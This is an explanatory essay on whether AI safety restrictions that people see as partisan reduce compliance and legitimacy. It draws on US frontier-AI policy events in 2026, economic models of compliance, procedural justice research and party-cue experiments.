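# When AI safety rules are seen as partisan: effects on compliance and legitimacy

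## What it means for a safety rule to be seen as partisan

A safety rule restricts a product or an activity to prevent harm. People see such a rule as partisan when they believe that the rule or its enforcement serves a political party or leader. This belief can be right or wrong, and people on any side of politics can hold it. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments restrict particular models, chips and companies, sometimes on unpublished evidence.

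Suppose a government orders a company to withdraw an AI model from sale. Officials say the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids run on, but they keep the tests behind this claim secret. The company's chief executive has spent the past year criticising the government. A rival has received no such order, though its model appears about as capable. People outside the government can only guess whether the danger is real and whether officials would have acted against a friendlier company. Based on those guesses, the company must decide how fully to cooperate, its customers whether to wait, and a judge how far to trust the officials.

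### Motive, belief, merits and enforcement

Critics of an order like this one tend to run four complaints together.

A rule has a partisan motive when officials adopt it to help their own party or leader, or to hurt an opponent. Officials may manage to hide that motive. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to the newest models before an election, but not the Democratic committee. If nobody found out, this would be a partisan act that no one perceived as partisan. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that any government that vets models before release could extract concessions from AI companies, because they would need its approval to earn revenue.

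Perceived partisanship is the belief that a rule or its enforcement serves a party's or leader's interests, whether or not it does. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls (legal limits on sending technology abroad or releasing it to foreign nationals) to restrict two models from the AI company Anthropic. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and mainly wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress allowed that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but saw little reason to give this one the benefit of the doubt. Proof that the models were dangerous would not fully answer either critic, because officials can act for good and bad reasons at the same time.

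The right has its own version of this suspicion. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI in a suit against Colorado's AI law, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted a statement objecting to products that "advance a radical, far left worldview". Colorado's law deals with algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic accidents, but the complaint is similar, that a rule presented as protecting people carries one party's programme. Such associations predate the current administration. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) described how European safety advocates became allied with civil society groups whose demands right-wing parties and industry disliked, which made the label "decel", for someone who wants to slow technology down, likely to stick to them. Critics from the opposite direction said that proposed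 testing requirements were regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, where they matched what the leading AI developers already wanted.

Someone who opposes a rule on its merits thinks it would do more harm than good no matter who wrote it. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that government licensing could become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents" and shut out newer firms. The same article praised the administration for criticising European regulation, so hostility to the White House is a poor explanation of the objection. A rough test is whether the critic would say the same thing if the other party had proposed the rule, but this is hard to apply. Leicht observed that critics of California's S.B. 1047, a strict safety bill that the governor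 vetoed in 2024, mostly kept opposing it after its supporters made substantive concessions. A coalition that would no longer consider changes to the bill would do this, but so would people who sincerely thought the amended bill was still bad.

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some offenders and not to comparable others for an improper reason. A ban on models that can attack power grids might deserve everyone's support, but the order in the hypothetical would still be unfair if officials had spared an equally dangerous rival because its owners were friends of the president. To show selective enforcement, a critic needs a comparable case and preferably a published standard. Both are scarce for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal policy in June 2026 as a series of case-by-case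 interventions without clear rules. In October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders were unsure which models it covered. Even with a published standard, when one company reaches a dangerous capability first, a scrupulously fair regulator would restrict that company alone, and from outside this looks much like persecution.

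These complaints call for different answers. Releasing the test results might persuade someone who doubts the danger, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks officials ignored the rival. Rewriting the rule may resolve a critic's objections to its content without easing their suspicion of officials' motives. People act on what they believe, so perceived partisanship can change their behaviour even when officials acted honestly.

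### What distrust can change

A company can obey an order it considers illegitimate, and a customer can avoid a rule without breaking the law. This section uses five terms to distinguish such cases.

- Compliance is doing what a rule requires, from conviction, habit or fear of penalty. In June 2026 OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of vetted organisations. It said at the time, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported, that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Strictly speaking this was compliance with a request. The Center for American Progress attributed it at least partly to fear, since OpenAI had just watched the government restrict Anthropic.
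- Evasion is breaking a rule covertly while remaining subject to it. Illinois's AI law typically gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A developer that recorded such an incident as a routine software fault, and told nobody, would be evading the law.
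- Exit is lawfully moving to a product, supplier or jurisdiction that the rule does not reach. A German hospital that gives up a restricted American model for a Chinese one has exited. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that American limits could hand Chinese developers exactly this kind of sale.
- Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed even by those who disagree. Anthropic has argued, as Transformer noted, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A company with that view can fight a particular order while accepting that somebody should have the power to issue one.
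- Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, staff, information and cooperation that a regulator needs in order to act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. If those companies withdrew, the centre could keep every member of its staff and still lose its early view of what is coming.

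Compliance is the easiest of these to observe, at least when it means keeping a model off the market, so it can be misleading. OpenAI did what officials asked but objected to the process in the same announcement. Anyone who looked only at the model's release would have missed the objection.

### Whose reactions matter

AI companies have the most direct means of resistance. They can sue, as xAI did in Colorado, or lobby for repeal. They can also comply narrowly, handing over only what an order requires. Narrow compliance may be the most damaging response, because regulators get much of their information about unreleased models from the companies that build them. Employees can resign, refuse to work on a project, or report their employer's violations. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report, while New York's legislators removed a similar protection from theirs, according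 to CSIS. Even with legal protection, an engineer who sees the regulator as a political weapon has less reason to bring it evidence.

Users can switch products or look for a way around a restriction. Many can also turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers lose control of these models once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) explained in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so a regulator that drives users towards them cannot easily get those users back. Foreign customers can also change suppliers, and their governments can fund domestic alternatives or decline to match American controls with their own.

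Distrust can lead to more regulation as well as less. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar "because many are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). State officials who suspect Washington of serving the industry can write stricter rules of their own, and those who suspect it of persecuting a company can challenge it in court or withhold cooperation.

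Courts can suspend a rule, strike it down, or make officials produce their reasons, but only after someone sues, and they need a legal ground beyond suspicion of partisanship. Their power also limits regulators whom nobody suspects of partisanship. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argued that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models at all. Voters act more slowly and less precisely than any of these groups. They can hardly disobey an order addressed to an AI company, but they choose the people who will keep, rewrite or repeal it.

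### Who can restrict frontier AI

As of December 2026, Congress has the widest power over frontier AI in the United States, but it has so far produced mostly drafts. A bipartisan House text would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate text would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Federal agencies have to work with older statutes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory licensing of models not authorized by statute. The White House relies on agreements. A June executive order created a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release, which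 *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) called involuntary licensing in practice. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The president cannot cancel these laws by decree, because executive orders do not override state law on their own (Manatt, a law firm, *The Coming AI Preemption War*). The European Union has one binding statute, the AI Act, which covers more models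 and a wider range of harms than any American state law.

### Why other fields supply most of the evidence

Very few AI restrictions exist to study. The Center for American Progress called the June 2026 use of export controls against a frontier model unprecedented, the state laws are recent, and the White House accord is about two months old. Most evidence on how political distrust changes behaviour therefore comes from health rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, antitrust cases, and export controls on other goods. Each resembles AI regulation in some respects but differs in important ones.

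The largest difference between pandemic rules and AI safety rules is how many people or companies have to comply. In a pandemic, millions of individuals each decide, often in private, whether to follow a rule. CSIS writes that "only a handful of firms" have the computing resources, expertise and money to keep working at the frontier of AI. Using public estimates from May 2026, it counted three models, from two companies, above the computing threshold in California's law. That count is probably too low, since it includes no Anthropic models, but even several times as many would still be very few. If distrust lowers compliance with a health rule by five percentage points, the rule still provides most of its benefit. A five-point drop has no clear meaning among six companies, and a single company that doesn't comply could defeat the rule's purpose if it has the dangerous model.

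Companies also have a different relationship with the government than people deciding whether to wear a mask do. They have lawyers, government contracts and products awaiting approval, and officials know who they are. This gives them reasons to comply with rules they distrust, and also better ways to fight those rules openly. Findings about individuals may apply fairly well to users, employees and voters, but they apply much less well to a board deciding whether to release a model.

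Antitrust is a closer comparison to AI regulation because its targets are also large companies with good lawyers. But merger cases are usually decided on evidence that both sides can contest before a judge, and the government rarely has to act within days to stop a danger it cannot describe publicly. Export controls on computer chips involve more of the secrecy and foreign-policy stakes that AI does, but chip smugglers have to get their goods past customs officers, while someone stealing a model's weights can copy them without moving any physical goods.

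## Why a suspected motive might change compliance

The simplest theory of compliance leaves out the rule-maker's motive. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In this view, offenders have the same basic motivations as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this kind of reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer hides some income whenever the expected penalty on a hidden dollar is smaller than the tax on a declared one, regardless of whether the taxpayer voted for the government that set the rate.

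A suspected motive could still change behaviour in such a model by changing what people expect to happen to them. A company that thinks officials want an excuse to punish it should expect closer inspection, which gives it more reason to comply. Fear of this kind may have contributed to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. A company that thinks officials favour it should expect leniency. So if only penalties mattered, the government's allies would comply less with a rule that looked partisan, and its critics would comply more.

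### Penalties and the duty to obey

Some people obey rules that they could easily get away with breaking. One way to allow for this is to add legitimacy to the calculation. A person or company then complies if

c ≤ pF + L

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, F is the penalty, and L is the felt duty to obey, measured in the same units as the cost.

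Suppose a required safety test costs a developer $10 million, the penalty for skipping it is $30 million, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. The expected penalty is $6 million, so the developer would skip the test if it considered only penalties. If its sense of duty to obey the rule is worth another $5 million, its total incentive to comply is $11 million, and it runs the test. If its managers then become convinced that the rule is a political weapon, and the value of that duty falls to $2 million, the total drops to $8 million and the developer skips the test. With a 90% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $27 million, and the developer would comply in either case.

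Lost legitimacy therefore matters most where detection is weak. A regulator can make up for the loss by raising the detection rate. In the example, a rate of about 17% was enough before the managers changed their minds, and afterwards it takes about 27%. In Becker's model, such an increase requires more spending, because a higher chance of conviction takes more police, courts and equipment.

This suggests that distrust should reduce compliance with some AI rules more than others. A ban on selling a model is easy to police, but duties to test models and report incidents are not, so a company that suspects the motive behind the rules would probably neglect those duties first.

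The inequality is crude. It seems important that p can fall along with L, since distrust also discourages employees from reporting violations. Even if a 90% detection rate would be high enough to make a loss of trust harmless, that loss may lower the rate.

A company may also expect punishment whatever it does. Deterrence depends on the difference between the expected punishment for disobeying and for obeying. If q is the chance that officials will penalise the company even when it complies, the condition for compliance becomes c ≤ (p − q)F + L. If the developer with L at $2 million and detection at 90% thinks hostile officials have a 65% chance of finding a pretext to penalise it anyway, compliance saves it only $7.5 million in expected penalties. Adding the $2 million of duty gives $9.5 million, which is less than the cost of the test. Strong detection therefore protects compliance only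 while companies believe that obeying will help them avoid punishment.

### Where the duty comes from

The best-known account of L is the psychologist Tom Tyler's argument that it depends on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes its decisions. People look at whether officials listen to them, apply rules neutrally, treat them with respect and seem to have decent motives. If so, they see the authority as legitimate and obey it even when a decision goes against them. A suspicion of partisanship undermines trust in officials' neutrality and motives. A company that believes officials made up their minds beforehand will give them little credit for being courteous or holding long hearings.

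*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. Interviewers asked about the police and courts, and about how far respondents themselves obeyed the law. Tyler's summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, reports that both legitimacy and the perceived morality of the law influenced everyday compliance. In a later review, Tyler (2015) concluded that legitimacy shapes law-related behaviour at least as effectively as fear of punishment does.

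Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2012), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguished the sense of obligation to obey from the obedience it is supposed to produce. They traced the obligation to procedural justice and the trustworthiness of government, and examined these relationships with African survey data. In a thesis on policing, Posch instead divided legitimacy into a duty to obey, which affected whether people complied with the law, and a feeling that the police shared their values, which affected whether they were willing to cooperate. That distinction could matter a good deal for AI, where a regulator needs companies to volunteer information as well as follow orders. A company that no longer felt the regulator shared its values might stop volunteering information but still obey out of duty.

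Duty may also depend on what other people do. The political scientist Margaret Levi argues that citizens pay taxes and go to war beyond the point where coercion could make them if they think the government is fair and other citizens are doing their share. Levi calls this contingent consent. Citizens can withdraw it when they believe officials have ignored their interests or betrayed them. *Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022) gives some groups' reactions to COVID safety requirements as an example of what happens without public confidence, and argues that officials must show competence to earn that confidence.

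Under contingent consent, selective enforcement can reduce compliance even among companies that nobody has singled out. Imagine six identical developers. Complying costs each of them 10 and the expected penalty for not complying is 6, so each complies only if its sense of duty is worth at least 4. Suppose trust in officials contributes 2 to that sense of duty, and each rival that a developer sees complying adds 0.5. When all six comply, each developer's sense of duty is worth 4.5, so they all continue. If officials then excuse two favoured companies, the remaining four each see only three rivals complying. Their sense of duty drops to 3.5, and all four stop. Real companies aren't identical and would probably not all stop at once, but in a group this small, a couple of exemptions can considerably reduce compliance.

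### Whether the duty comes first

Much of the evidence for Tyler's theory comes from interviews in which people say what they think of an authority and how they behave. The causation could run the other way. People who have always obeyed the police may conclude that the police deserve it, and people who have often been fined may decide that the police are unfair. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner, Mays and colleagues, 2019) took up this objection, which Nagin and Telep had pressed in 2017. Nagin and Telep returned to the question in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* after several new studies, and still saw no good evidence that policies to make officials behave more fairly cause people to obey the law more.

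Surveys that follow the same people over time have not established Tyler's view that seeing the police as fair makes people feel more obliged to obey. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) used three waves of interviews with 617 people, most of them in high-crime areas of Baltimore. People's earlier views of police fairness did little to predict how obliged they later felt to obey. There was some evidence that feeling obliged predicted later views of fairness, but only between the second and third waves.

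Weisburd (2022) reported a randomised trial in which some police officers working in crime hot spots received training in procedural justice. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and recorded crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the comparison areas. Residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but they did not rate the police as more legitimate than residents elsewhere did, to a statistically significant degree. Fairer treatment may have reduced crime without changing how legitimate residents felt the police were. The surveys may also have missed a change among the fairly small number of residents who dealt with the officers. Posch is more favourable to Tyler, and found that most of the causal evidence fits the theory.

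People may also call a decision legitimate because they like it. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a congestion charge. Its opponents may accept it less and judge the procedure more harshly because they oppose the charge. A better procedure increases acceptance only if it makes people think the process was fair and that belief makes them more willing to accept the result. If a reform raised perceived fairness by 0.4 points, and each point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.3, the reform would raise acceptance by only 0.12.

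Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that experimentally varied the procedure, three of which measured whether people accepted the decision. Their own 28 experiments, some using written scenarios and some in the field, varied who made a policy decision and how. People cared about fair procedures, but whether they got the outcome they wanted had by far the strongest influence on acceptance. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports a similar pattern in two survey experiments, where respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

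I find this objection more troubling than the one about reversed causation, because a company that has just lost a product will dislike the order under any president. Its complaint of political bias may be sincere but result mostly from the loss. The reactions of companies that gained from the order would be more informative. If rivals that picked up the lost customers also thought the order was political, disappointment could not explain their view.

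Still, most of these studies vary the procedure and not the motive, and the motive may determine whether the procedure has any effect. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, asked 128 students to imagine competing for a promotion that a manager from another department would award. Some read that the manager often favoured people from that department, and others read that this never happened. A chance to argue their case made students more willing to accept the decision only when the manager had a reputation for being unbiased. A second experiment found the same pattern in people's intentions to protest. There was also some evidence that the outcome mattered more when the manager seemed biased. A hypothetical promotion is very different from an order to withdraw an AI model, but the results suggest that a regulator with a partisan reputation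 can't overcome it just by holding hearings.

### A restriction as evidence of danger

Customers, investors and foreign governments may not have to obey a safety restriction. For them, it is mainly evidence about the model, because officials have seen tests that nobody else has and have acted as if the model were dangerous. The more often the same officials would have restricted a safe model, the less the restriction should change an outsider's mind.

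Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a model puts the chance of danger at 0.2. A neutral regulator restricts 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones, which makes 18 correct orders and 4 mistaken ones. If the outsider hears that this regulator has restricted a model, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is dangerous rises to 18 out of 22, or about 0.82.

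A regulator hostile to the company might also restrict 90% of its dangerous models, but 60% of the safe ones as well. It would again issue 18 correct orders, along with 48 that have no good basis. The chance that a restricted model is dangerous would then be 18 out of 66, or about 0.27, hardly higher than before the order.

Both regulators restrict the same 18 dangerous models. If a model is one of them, the hostile regulator's order is as correct as the neutral one's, and a customer who disregards it is being reasonable but is wrong. Suppose a hospital would lose $10 million by giving up the model, and expects to lose $15 million by keeping it if it is dangerous. After an order from the neutral regulator, the expected loss from keeping the model is about $12.3 million, so the hospital gives it up. After an order from the hostile regulator, that loss is about $4.1 million, so the hospital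 keeps it.

Outsiders usually don't know which kind of regulator they are dealing with. If they think the two equally likely, an order should raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 41%. But the hostile regulator issues three times as many orders, so the order should also raise their estimate of the chance that the regulator is hostile from 50% to 75%. A regulator can therefore lose credibility by issuing a justified order. Proof that the model was dangerous would bring the suspicion back down only to 50%, because either regulator would probably have restricted a dangerous model.

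The same order will move people who start with different views of the regulator further apart about the danger. Someone who began by putting the chance of hostility at 10% should end up putting the chance that the model is dangerous at 68%. Someone who began at 90% should end up at 29%, and neither would be reasoning badly. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, showed that, in a model of rational voters, negative information about a candidate can even strengthen a voter's good opinion of that candidate. In the example here, an order would make people think a model safer than before only if they believed that officials restrict safe models more often than dangerous ones. That suspicion is fairly extreme, but possible where officials seem to be protecting a careless favourite from a careful competitor.

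### Warnings from unlikely people

By the same arithmetic, an order is more credible when it comes from a regulator that dislikes restrictions. Suppose reluctant officials restrict only 60% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, they issue 12 correct orders and, on average, 0.8 mistaken ones. A model they restrict therefore has about a 0.94 chance of being dangerous.

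| Regulator | Dangerous models restricted | Safe models restricted | Chance of danger after an order | Chance of danger with no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Hostile to the company | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Reluctant to restrict | 60% | 1% | 94% | 9% |

The reluctant regulator is the most persuasive when it acts, but it leaves eight of the 20 dangerous models on the market. When it takes no action against a model, that is less reassuring than if a neutral regulator had taken none.

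In political science research on advice, Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have good reason to prefer a biased adviser. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who normally favours a course of action warns against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. Calvert also found that under some reasonable conditions people should seek out sources that lean their own way. A conservative who listens mainly to conservatives may therefore be using information sensibly. This is a problem for regulators, because warnings from the other party may never reach the people who most need to hear them.

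Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) extended the reasoning from advisers to governments in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* The title refers to President Richard Nixon, a longstanding anti-communist who opened relations with communist China. In their model, the government knows more than voters about whether circumstances call for an unusual policy. Voters know roughly where each party stands but can't see every shift inside it. When a left-wing government proposes a left-wing policy, they can't tell whether circumstances require it or the party just wanted it. When the same government proposes a right-wing policy, ideology is a poor explanation, so voters are more likely to believe the policy is necessary.

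In their working paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) found that moderate right-wing policies are still more likely to come from right-wing parties, while extreme ones are more likely to come from left-wing parties. This reversal is most likely when the policy change is large and rare, needs majority support, and has to win that support before anyone can see the results. Their examples include the market reforms in Argentina under the Peronist Carlos Menem and the peace that Menachem Begin, an Israeli hawk, made with Egypt. They also gave a counterexample in Margaret Thatcher, who believed in privatisation and privatised British industry.

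A ban on a frontier model would meet most of these conditions. It would be drastic and uncommon, and the public would have to judge it before knowing whether a disaster would have followed. But the argument requires officials to be reluctant to impose that particular restriction. If an administration dislikes regulation in general but also dislikes the company concerned, an outsider has to decide whether its reluctance to regulate matters more than its likely wish to persecute the company.

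Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, also distinguish issues that depend on information from issues that depend on values. A surprising messenger can help with the first kind, such as whether a model can break into a power grid, because everyone could agree if they knew the facts. Whether the government should ever have the power to license software is largely a matter of values, and a conservative who comes out in favour of licensing may convince others only that the speaker has changed sides.

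### Rules that may not last

A company may think a rule is fair and the danger is real, but still do less to comply because it expects the next government to drop the rule. In the 1995 version of Cukierman and Tommasi's model, an incumbent who wins re-election has to carry out the promised policy, but a challenger who wins can choose a different one. Voters and companies planning several years ahead both know this.

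Suppose a rule requires a developer to run certain security tests every year. It can build its own testing facility for $12 million, which will last eight years, or pay outsiders $3 million a year. If the rule is sure to last eight years, building is clearly cheaper, at $12 million against $24 million. But suppose there is an election in two years, and the other party has promised repeal. The developer can pay outsiders $6 million for the first two years and build only if the rule survives. If the chance of survival is s, the expected cost of waiting is 6 + 12s, in millions of dollars. Waiting is cheaper whenever s is below one half. (This ignores interest, which would favour waiting even more, and gives no value to a facility that lasts beyond the eight years.)

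The developer complies fully in either case, so an inspector who checked only whether it had done the tests would see no difference. But it invests less in things that take years to produce benefits, such as secure buildings, trained staff and research into better tests. For frontier AI, these may matter more than the annual paperwork.

Expected repeal has less to do with motive than the other mechanisms do. A rule's vulnerability to repeal depends on whether both parties support it, not on whether it was written honestly or vindictively. Expecting repeal can also help to bring it about. Companies that have paid for expensive facilities to comply have some reason to want competitors to bear the same cost, so they may defend the rule when a new government arrives. Companies that rented what they needed because they expected repeal have no such investment to protect.

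### Defiance and loyalty

Two rival explanations from psychology involve little of this calculation. One is the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. Reactance is the urge to recover a freedom when somebody threatens to take it away. People who feel it may want a forbidden product more than before, or break a rule to show that they can. A suspected political motive could make the threat feel more deliberate, and therefore more provoking.

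Reactance can push L below zero in the inequality, which a loss of legitimacy alone cannot do. A company with no sense of duty would still follow a rule that cost it nothing, but someone experiencing reactance might break even that rule. The theory seems better suited to individual users, who might download an open-weight model because officials had told them not to, than to a company whose lawyers review its decisions. But founders and chief executives are individuals too, and some have considerable control over what their companies do.

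The other explanation is identity-based reasoning. People care about belonging to their party, so they may accept or reject a claim according to what it would mean for their side. They pay attention to evidence that suits their loyalties and find reasons to dismiss the rest. A Republican might doubt a danger because Democrats warn about it, or a Democrat because a Republican president acted on it. Experiments on party cues are often taken as evidence of identity-based reasoning, as are those on solution aversion, the tendency to deny a problem when its proposed remedy is unwelcome. But the Bayesian account predicts much of the same behaviour, since people who trust their own party's judgement should update more on what it says.

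Identity could also explain why fair treatment matters, if people take it as a sign that their group respects them. Posch's results count against that explanation, at least for the police, because a personal sense of power, rather than social identity, mediated the effect of fair treatment on legitimacy.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. A fall in compliance would be consistent with most of them, but they differ in what should make the fall larger or smaller.

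| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of penalties alone | Companies out of favour comply more, and the government's friends comply less |
| Lost duty to obey | Compliance falls mainly where violations are hard to detect, and proof of danger does not fully restore it |
| Weak evidence of danger | Confirmation from a laboratory that sceptics trust closes most of the gap between them and everyone else |
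| Expected repeal | Long-term investment falls as a change of government becomes likelier, even among companies that trust the regulator |
| Reactance | Demand for the restricted product rises above its earlier level, and a request provokes less resistance than an order |
| Identity-based reasoning | People follow their party's current position, whatever its leaders used to say and whatever outside experts find |

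Weak evidence and identity are the hardest explanations to separate. An experiment that changes only the party behind a rule can't separate them, because people use a party label to judge both whom to trust and which side they are supposed to be on. A better test would keep the party fixed and vary the leader's record. If Republicans are weighing evidence, a Republican leader who has opposed AI regulation for years should persuade them of a danger more easily than one who has always wanted more of it, and should also persuade some Democrats. If they are following their party, the two leaders should be about equally persuasive to Republicans, and neither should persuade many Democrats.

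## Experiments that vary who backs a rule

Most experiments on this subject use a simpler design, in which researchers describe the same policy to everyone but change which party or leader appears to support it. This information is called a party cue, and people can use it as a shortcut for judging the policy. Researchers assign the cues at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the cue and not from opinions people already held.

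### Party over policy

*Party Over Policy*, a 2003 paper by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, reported four such studies of college students with strong political views. In the first, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives read what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. One version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and other benefits. The other offered $250 a month and cut families off for life after a year and a half. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Half the students read that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the proposal, along with 10% of Republicans. The rest read the reverse. All the students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

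| Proposal and backers | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh welfare policy backed by Democrats much more than a generous one backed by Republicans, and conservatives gave their highest score to the generous policy when Republicans backed it. Students did respond to the content when they saw no party label. In a second study, of 54 liberals, those who saw no label gave the generous policy an average score of 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who said they knew little.

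Policies also tended to score better when they went against their backers' reputation. With Republican support, the generous policy averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. This fits the theory of unlikely messengers, although Cohen had not predicted it and the matching difference with Democratic support was only marginally significant.

In the fourth study, 49 liberal students read about a job training programme for people on welfare and wrote a signed editorial about it, which they thought would inform public policy. Of the students who saw no party label, 76% wrote in favour. Of those told that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it. The label also changed how students imagined the programme. Those who knew of the Democrats' opposition were more likely to picture menial work, and the others good jobs. Some students had read vague arguments for the programme and others had read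 solid evidence that it worked. The label made only the vague arguments seem weaker, but students who had read the evidence turned against the programme just as much.

This would be bad news for a regulator that hopes to win over sceptics by publishing its test results. But the samples were tiny, and Cohen recruited committed partisans. Cohen also expected party cues to matter most when the facts are ambiguous and the issue clearly concerns the party. The facts about a model's danger are ambiguous to the public when officials have tested it in secret. But AI is less clearly a party issue than welfare, at least for now, since both parties contain supporters and opponents of strict rules.

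The students mostly denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it influenced other people. A user or chief executive who says that politics doesn't affect their view of a safety order may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

### Disliking the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that Republicans are sceptical about environmental science partly because they dislike the proposed remedies. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes one of their experiments, in which participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then considered a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, such as through new green technology, 55% did. Democrats'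 answers did not depend on the policy. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

This experiment varied the remedy but not the party behind it, so a Republican could doubt global warming without suspecting anyone's motives. A comparable AI experiment might tell all participants that a model can attack power grids, then propose federal licensing to half of them and compulsory private insurance to the rest. If conservatives were more likely to believe in the danger when the remedy was insurance, a regulator might gain more by changing the policy than by insisting that it is acting in good faith.

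The size of the effect is hard to believe, however, because the gap of 33 percentage points came from an experiment with fewer than 200 people, only some of them Republicans. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Campbell and Kay co-authored, tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. This is a good reason to expect that rewording an AI rule would have much smaller effects than the 2014 figures suggest.

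### Experts and their neutrality

Party cues also work outside the United States. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged a plan for either an 18-month lockdown to keep cases down or a six-month lockdown with fewer restrictions to help the economy. The survey attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts.

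Across the seven countries, people supported a plan more when their own side proposed it than when the other side did. Plans from experts and coalitions won wider support and divided people less. The United States was not unusually polarised, and experts and coalitions reduced division most in Sweden. People also tended to support plans from those they liked and trusted, though these feelings explained only about 4% of the variation in support that other factors did not. That autumn, Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of the American respondents about proposals for sharing vaccines between countries and found the same pattern.

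This experiment comes closest to testing who should propose an AI restriction, and its results favour technical experts or leaders of both parties. But the survey described the experts as nonpartisan, and many people would not assume that officials at an AI testing agency, who answer to a president, are neutral.

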